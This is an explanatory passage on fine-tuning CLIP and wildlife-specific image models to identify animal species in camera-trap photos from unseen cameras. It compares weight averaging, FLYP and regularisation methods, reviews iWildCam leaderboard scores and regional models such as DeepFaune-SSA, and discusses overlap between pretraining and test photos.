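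Pretraining alone does not make CLIP a useful camera-trap classifier. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and it can classify a photo without further training (*zero-shot* classification) by finding the closest match among sentences such as "a photo of an ocelot". *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the mid-sized CLIP ViT-B/16 had a zero-shot macro F1 of 8.7 at the old cameras in WILDS and 11.0 at the new ones.

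Those two scores are also a rough check on whether the 48 test cameras are harder to classify. Both sets of cameras were new to zero-shot CLIP, and it did no worse on the test cameras. Harder cameras are therefore less likely to explain the drop, although the scores are very low and the two sets contain different species.

### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

Fine-tuning the whole network changes its features as well as its last layer. Training on the waterhole photos doesn't penalize the network for strengthening its mud feature or weakening its horn feature. The more the weights change, the more the network can lose of what it learned from the web.

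The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet photos. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets, which include sketches and unusual photos, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Two runs of the smaller ViT-B/16 with learning rates a factor of ten apart differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets, so ImageNet accuracy alone could not have shown which run did better on the shifted sets.

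On iWildCam, fine-tuning did not cause an outright loss of this kind, because zero-shot CLIP already scored so low. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, training only the last layer of ViT-B/16 gave a macro F1 of 31.1 at new cameras, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 35.0. The open question for camera traps is whether a gentler procedure would have raised the score more.

Two simple procedures try to limit the damage. *LP-FT* trains the last layer first and the whole network afterwards, so that an untrained last layer doesn't distort good features in the first steps. *L2-SP* adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights θ₀:

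loss on the training photos + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy for use after fine-tuning, which they call WiSE-FT. It averages the pretrained weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁, one by one:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Suppose the pretrained network gives horns a weight of 0.8 and mud a weight of 0 as evidence for impala, and fine-tuning changes these to 1.2 and 0.6. With α = 0.5, the averaged weights are 1.0 for horns and 0.3 for mud, so mud counts for 30% as much as horns instead of 50%. Real networks are not linear, and averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from the pretrained weights.

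On ImageNet, the averaged model scored 86.8% on the original test set and 76.9% on the shifted test sets, beating the fine-tuned model on both. On iWildCam, Wortsman's team used the large ViT-L/14 with 336-by-336-pixel photos. Averaging raised macro F1 from 52.1 to 55.8 at old cameras and from 39.9 to 46.1 at new ones.

Later experiments did not reproduce a gain of that size. When Goyal and colleagues applied the same averaging to an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/16, its scores did not change. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that averaging with α = 0.5 improved every tested method on DomainNet, a collection of photos, sketches and other pictures, but worsened the results on iWildCam. The paper points to CLIP's poor zero-shot performance on camera-trap photos, which means the fine-tuned model is averaged with a weak one.

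The zero-shot model was weak in Wortsman's experiment too, so that explanation also has to fit Wortsman's result. Two differences between the experiments could matter. First, Goyal's team chose α by the score at old cameras, which apparently led to α = 1, or no averaging, for the ordinary model. A fixed α of 0.5 might have raised the score at new cameras while lowering it at old ones. Second, Wortsman's fine-tuned model was weak before averaging. It scored 39.9 at new cameras, while other teams that fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L in the ordinary way scored 41.4 and 43.5. Averaging may have helped because fine-tuning had moved the model too far from its zero-shot weights. No experiment has tested either explanation.

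Researchers normally fine-tune many versions of a model with different settings and keep only the best. *Model soups* (2022) instead averages the weights of several versions. A *uniform soup* includes all of them. A *greedy soup* adds them one at a time and keeps each only if it improves accuracy on held-out data, which excludes models whose weights are too far from the others. The greedy soup did better in the paper's experiments. Either method produces a single network, so it takes no more computing time in the field than one of the original models.

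A model soup, which averages the weights of several fine-tuning runs, should cancel differences that arise by chance between them. It has no obvious way to cancel a shortcut that every run learns, and every run trains on the same images of impala at the same waterhole. If three runs give mud a weight of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 as evidence for impala, the average is still 0.6. Averaging with the pretrained model is more likely to help at new cameras because that model wasn't trained on the waterhole images, provided it has learned something about the animals.

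### Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss

FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", keeps CLIP's original training task. One step works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of B labelled photos and turns each label into a sentence, such as "a photo of an ocelot".
2. The image network turns each photo into a list of numbers Iᵢ, and the text network turns each sentence into a list Tᵢ. The program scales every list to length 1.
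3. It calculates the similarity Iᵢ · Tⱼ between every photo and every sentence in the batch.
4. It updates both networks to raise the similarity of matching pairs relative to all the others.

The loss is

Σᵢ −log [ exp(Iᵢ·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iᵢ·Tⱼ) ] + Σᵢ −log [ exp(Iᵢ·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ·Tᵢ) ]

In the first part, the program picks the sentence that belongs to a photo, and in the second, it picks the photo that belongs to a sentence. To classify a new photo, it picks the species whose sentence is most similar to the photo. Ordinary fine-tuning updates only the image network and a last layer with one set of weights per species.

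For each photo, the loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even when it describes the same class. About 37% of the WILDS training photos are empty, so a batch of 256 contains about 95 empty photos, and the loss pushes each of them away from about 94 equally correct captions. Surprisingly, accuracy fell by 1.3 points when Goyal's team masked these conflicts on a two-class set of tumour images. They did not report the same test on iWildCam.

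The table gives their macro F1 scores on iWildCam. Every row uses CLIP ViT-B/16, so only the fine-tuning procedure differs:

| Fine-tuning | Old cameras | New cameras | Old, averaged with pretrained | New, averaged with pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 44.5 | 31.1 | 45.5 | 31.7 |
| Whole network, ordinary loss | 48.1 | 35.0 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| L2-SP | 48.6 | 35.3 | 48.6 | 35.3 |
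| LP-FT | 49.7 | 34.7 | 50.2 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 52.5 | 37.1 |

FLYP clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning at old cameras, by 4.1 points. At new cameras it gained 0.6 points, or 2.1 with averaging. FLYP's 95% confidence interval at new cameras is ±1.2 points over five runs, so the smaller gain is indistinguishable from noise and the larger one is probably real but modest. The comparison is otherwise fair, since the team tuned every method and chose all settings on the ID validation set, without using the new cameras.

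Goyal and colleagues did two further runs to test why FLYP works. Replacing its loss with the usual classification loss, while still updating both networks, lowered macro F1 by 2 points at old cameras and 0.6 at new ones. Keeping the text network fixed lowered it by 2.5 and 1.3 points. Neither change alone removes the whole gain at old cameras, and they say they don't fully understand why matching the pretraining loss helps.

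### Penalties for leaving the pretrained model

L2-SP limits how far the weights move, but a small change in some weights can affect a network's outputs more than a large change in others. Later methods therefore penalise changes in what the network calculates. LDIFS compares the pretrained and fine-tuned models' features for each photo, and Lipsum-FT compares their similarity scores between the photo and random pieces of text.

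*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* argues that these methods work with some CLIP networks and not with others. Its own method, FRR-FT, compares the outputs on distorted photos, which stand in for photos from new places. With f₀ for the pretrained model, f for the fine-tuned one and x̃ for a distorted copy of photo x, the training loss is

ordinary loss + λ₁ · average of |f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · average of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) )

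KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the pretrained model's, and the second keeps its predictions for a photo close to those for the distorted copy. On ImageNet, using both penalties worked better than using either alone.

Zero-shot CLIP has a macro F1 of about 10 on camera-trap photos, so it misidentifies most species most of the time. Setting the first penalty high trains the new model to repeat those mistakes. The second penalty should be safer because it doesn't depend on the pretrained model's answers. The distortions come from RandAugment, which on its own raised a ResNet-50's score at new cameras by 3.1 points in the Copy-Paste experiments. The paper reports accuracy on iWildCam, with different numbers of photos and cameras than WILDS uses, so we can't tell from its results whether its penalties beat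 FLYP on WILDS.

### The leading scores

The table lists the best-known iWildCam results alongside the 2021 baseline. Scores are macro F1, with the spread between runs in brackets where reported. A dash means the input size is not listed in the comparison by Goyal and colleagues, which copies the leaderboard.

| Entry | Year | Network | Outside data | Input size | Old cameras (ID) | New cameras (OOD) |
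|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 2021 | ViT-L/14 | CLIP's web images and captions | 336 | 55.8 | 46.1 |
| FLYP, averaged with pretrained | 2022 | ViT-L/14 | CLIP's web images and captions | 336 | 59.9 (0.7) | 46.0 (1.3) |
| Model soup | 2022 | ViT-L | CLIP's web images and captions | – | 57.6 (1.9) | 43.3 (1.0) |
| ERM | by 2022 | ViT-L | CLIP's web images and captions | – | 55.8 (1.9) | 41.4 (0.5) |
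| ERM | by 2022 | PNASNet | ImageNet | – | 52.8 (1.4) | 38.5 (0.6) |
| ABSGD | by 2022 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | – | 47.5 (1.6) | 33.0 (0.6) |
| ERM (baseline) | 2021 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 448 | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) |

Goyal's team claimed the highest reported score for FLYP, but Wortsman's team had reached 46.1 at new cameras a year earlier. The two methods are tied at new cameras, and FLYP is 4.1 points ahead at old ones. Copy-Paste with CLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 45.5 at new cameras, which is also within the noise of both.

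Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, ranked FLYP first on its list *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* in June 2026. Its list *Animal species (186 classes). Domains* ranked WiSE-FT first with 46.4. That score uses the value of α that did best on the test cameras themselves, so 46.1 is the fairer figure.

The first list has no entry later than August 2023, and neither shows a score above 46.4. This is weak evidence that scores have stopped rising, because neither list includes newer networks now used in wildlife software, such as DINOv3, and research groups can publish better results without submitting them to either list. The top leaderboard score is better read as the state of the art in 2022 than as the limit of what models can do on these photos in 2026.

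The second list also gives 186 classes and 324 locations, while the current WILDS version has 182 and 323. The 2021 paper on Fish also gives 324 locations, so the description may come from the dataset's first release, which put photos from the same burst in both the training and ID test sets. A score from that release would not belong in the table. The update to version 2.0 does not affect comparisons, because WILDS states that the labelled data and the metrics stayed the same.

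### How much comes from the network

FLYP with ViT-L/14 scores 15.0 points higher than the 2021 baseline at new cameras. Plain ERM with a ViT-L scores 10.4 points higher, so more than two-thirds of the improvement can be had without a special method, by changing the network, its pretraining and any accompanying training settings.

The remaining 4.6 points come from FLYP's loss, averaging with the pretrained model and probably a larger input size. Goyal's team gained 2.1 points from the first two together on ViT-B/16. They gained another 8.9 by switching to ViT-L/14 and enlarging the photos while keeping both.

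Input size matters for distant animals. CLIP's networks cut a photo into square patches, 16 pixels wide for ViT-B/16 and 14 for ViT-L/14. When a photo is shrunk to 224 pixels, the usual size for ViT-B/16, an animal that covers a tenth of its width is about 22 pixels wide, or 1.4 patches. In ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the same animal is about 34 pixels wide, or 2.4 patches. No published run on iWildCam changes only the network or only the input size, so how much each contributed to the 8.9 points is unknown.

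Broader pretraining does not guarantee a better score. After ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 35.0 at new cameras, below both PNASNet (38.5), which was pretrained only on ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 trained with Copy-Paste (36.5). A project with limited computing power and good animal masks might do as well with the ResNet-50.

Differences between teams also make methods harder to compare. Three teams fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L in the ordinary way and got OOD scores of 39.9, 41.4 and 43.5. That 3.6-point spread is larger than the model soup's 1.9-point lead over the leaderboard's ERM entry. A new fine-tuning method needs a baseline from the same team, with the same tuning effort, to show how much of its gain comes from the method.

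Most of the improvement at new cameras can be predicted from the improvement at old ones. The probit trend line used earlier for effective robustness has a slope of 1 and passes through the 2021 baseline. For FLYP's ID score of 59.9, it predicts an OOD score of Φ(0.251 − 0.421), or 43.2. FLYP's actual OOD score is 46.0, only 2.8 points higher. The large models still lose 10 to 14 points of macro F1 at new cameras, compared with 16 for the baseline.

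### Accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide

A project might choose the network that does best on ImageNet. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this approach in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, using six real-world image datasets, including the Caltech photos from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, tuning the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and schedule for each.

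Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more accurate on the Caltech photos. But the relationship was weak among networks above 70% on ImageNet. The fitted slope was 0.11, so a network 10 points better on ImageNet would be about 1 point better on the camera-trap photos. The correlation was 0.17, so ImageNet accuracy explained about 3% of the variation. Four of the other five collections had slopes of 0.05 or less.

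Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, with extra distortion of the training photos, and reached 83.4% accuracy on the Caltech photos. The 2018 study's Inception-v3 had classified 80.9% of whole images correctly at the same locations, on a slightly different selection of photos. Accuracy on this test rose little over those years, perhaps partly because some frames labelled with a species no longer show the animal.

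The study tested only locations that had supplied training photos, so it doesn't contradict the leaderboard, where PNASNet and the ViT-L gained at least as much at new cameras as at old ones. It does show that a network's rank on web photos is a poor predictor of how well it will handle camera-trap photos, even in the easier case of familiar locations. An ecologist choosing between two recent networks should compare them on held-out cameras.

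### Models trained on wildlife photos

CLIP was trained on general web images, but other groups have pretrained or fine-tuned models on wildlife photos from many projects, and ecologists can download several of them. SpeciesNet combines MegaDetector with a classifier trained on more than 65 million images. It covers more than 2,000 labels, rules out species that don't occur in the country where the photo was taken, and returns a broader label, such as a family, when its confidence is low. DeepFaune began as a classifier for European animals, and regional versions now exist for Britain and sub-Saharan Africa.

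Fergus compared four of these models in 2026 on photos from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The African version, DeepFaune-SSA, crops animals with MegaDetector v6 and classifies the crops with a large DINOv3 network, which had learned general image features without labels. Its 52,292 training images cover 33 kinds of animal, and none came from the three test collections. The other two models, YOLOv10x and YOLO26x, find and name animals in one step and learned from the same regional data. All four models received the same 27,678 photos with an exact species label:

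| Model | Correct species, all photos | Correct species, Malawi | Photos in which it found an animal | Macro F1, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 90.1% | 89.7% | 98.4% | 90.2 |
| SpeciesNet | 53.0% | 34.2% | 97.7% | 60.6 |
| YOLOv10x | 55.6% | 48.8% | 76.6% | 61.7 |
| YOLO26x | 54.7% | 46.9% | 75.5% | 61.3 |

DeepFaune-SSA's score varied little between desert, savanna and woodland, from 89.4% to 91.3%, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on one kind of background. Its mistakes included impala labelled as common duiker and spotted hyena labelled as jackal, often in infrared photos taken at night. The score is strong for three unseen countries, but the test contained no empty photos, so it doesn't measure any model's false alarms on moving grass. It also left out seven of DeepFaune-SSA's classes, among them gorilla and chimpanzee, because the three collections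 have no photos of them.

SpeciesNet scored low more because it often gave no species name than because it named the wrong species. It named a species for only 57% of the photos and was right for 93.6% of those. For another 31.7% it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Fergus counted these labels as wrong because a buffalo alert needs the species name. Counting them as correct would raise the score to about 85%. His rule is reasonable for alerts but too strict for a project that only wants to sort photos for later review. The test also favoured the regional model by including only species on that model's list.

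Regional training data are not enough, as the YOLO results show. When YOLOv10x found an animal, it named the species correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 92% for DeepFaune-SSA. If YOLOv10x had found as many animals as DeepFaune-SSA and still named 72% of them correctly, it would have scored about 71%. By that estimate, finding animals accounts for about 15 points of the 34-point difference and naming them for the other 19. The estimate is rough because the photos in which YOLOv10x missed the animal were probably harder than average, but both finding and naming animals seem to matter.

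Testing only on familiar cameras would have hidden most of this. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean average precision of 0.984 for a British YOLO26x detector with 31 classes. Its training and test photos came from the same pool of sites, and the paper leaves tests at entirely new sites to future work. The African detector with the same design named the right species in little more than half of the photos from new countries. The two figures measure different things on different animals, so the British model may well lose less accuracy at new sites, but 0.984 is not an estimate of its performance there. Two versions of the British DeepFaune pipeline, which crops photos before classifying them, reached 88.8% and 90.6% on photos from outside their training data.

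### Describing the animal in words

Vision-language models such as CLIP can also identify species that have no training photos. BioCLIP adapts CLIP's approach to biology by pairing images of plants, animals and fungi with their names and their place in the taxonomy. WildCLIP fine-tunes CLIP on camera-trap photos and their descriptions, using a method meant to preserve CLIP's original abilities.

*WildIng* adds written descriptions of the photo itself, on the theory that words such as "spotted coat" apply at any camera while the pixels around the animal change. A language model first writes several short descriptions of each species, and the program averages their features. For each cropped photo, a second model writes a description of the animal in view. The score for a species is then

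α · (similarity of the photo to the species text) + (1 − α) · (similarity of the photo's description to the species text)

WildIng trains only a small network that processes the photo's description and leaves everything else fixed, so it has few weights to memorise the training cameras. The paper reports a 30% improvement in BioCLIP's accuracy when the training photos are from the Serengeti and the test photos are from the American Southwest.

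That test also changes the continent and most of the species, so a gain there may come from better species descriptions rather than less reliance on background. The descriptions could also fail on the images that are hardest to classify, because describing a dark blur as a "small brown animal" adds little information to the pixels. A test on new cameras with familiar species would show whether the text helps with the problem in WILDS.

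### When pretraining photos overlap with the test

A camera counts as new only if none of its photos were used at any stage of the model's development. That was easy to guarantee when models were trained only on ImageNet and photos from the 243 WILDS cameras. It is much harder with a model trained on millions of photos, since public camera-trap collections are an obvious source for such training sets.

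CLIP's zero-shot scores are some evidence that it did not memorise the iWildCam photos with their species names, because a model that had should do better than a macro F1 of 11. CLIP may still have gained a subtler benefit from seeing similar photos without useful captions.

The risk is greater for wildlife models. DeepFaune-SSA's training set includes photos from the Wildlife Conservation Society, which also supplied the iWildCam photos. Fergus excluded the Society's data from his test for that reason, and anyone testing the model on iWildCam would first have to find out which cameras its training photos came from. The same caution applies to SpeciesNet, which was trained on 65 million images.

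Fergus also checked whether any test images appeared in the training set and found no identical ones. A looser search for similar-looking pictures found 7,042 possible pairs, but a pixel comparison and a check by eye ruled them all out. Most studies check less carefully, but this search covers only the classifier's 52,292 training images, not the photos used to train MegaDetector or DINOv3.

A search for copies also misses shared backgrounds. If the pretraining and test sets contain different photos from the same camera, the model has already been trained on the background in the test photo. Only a list of the cameras behind each pretraining set would reveal this overlap, and projects often withhold exact locations to protect threatened animals. Testing on photos from cameras installed after the model's release avoids the problem without such a list.
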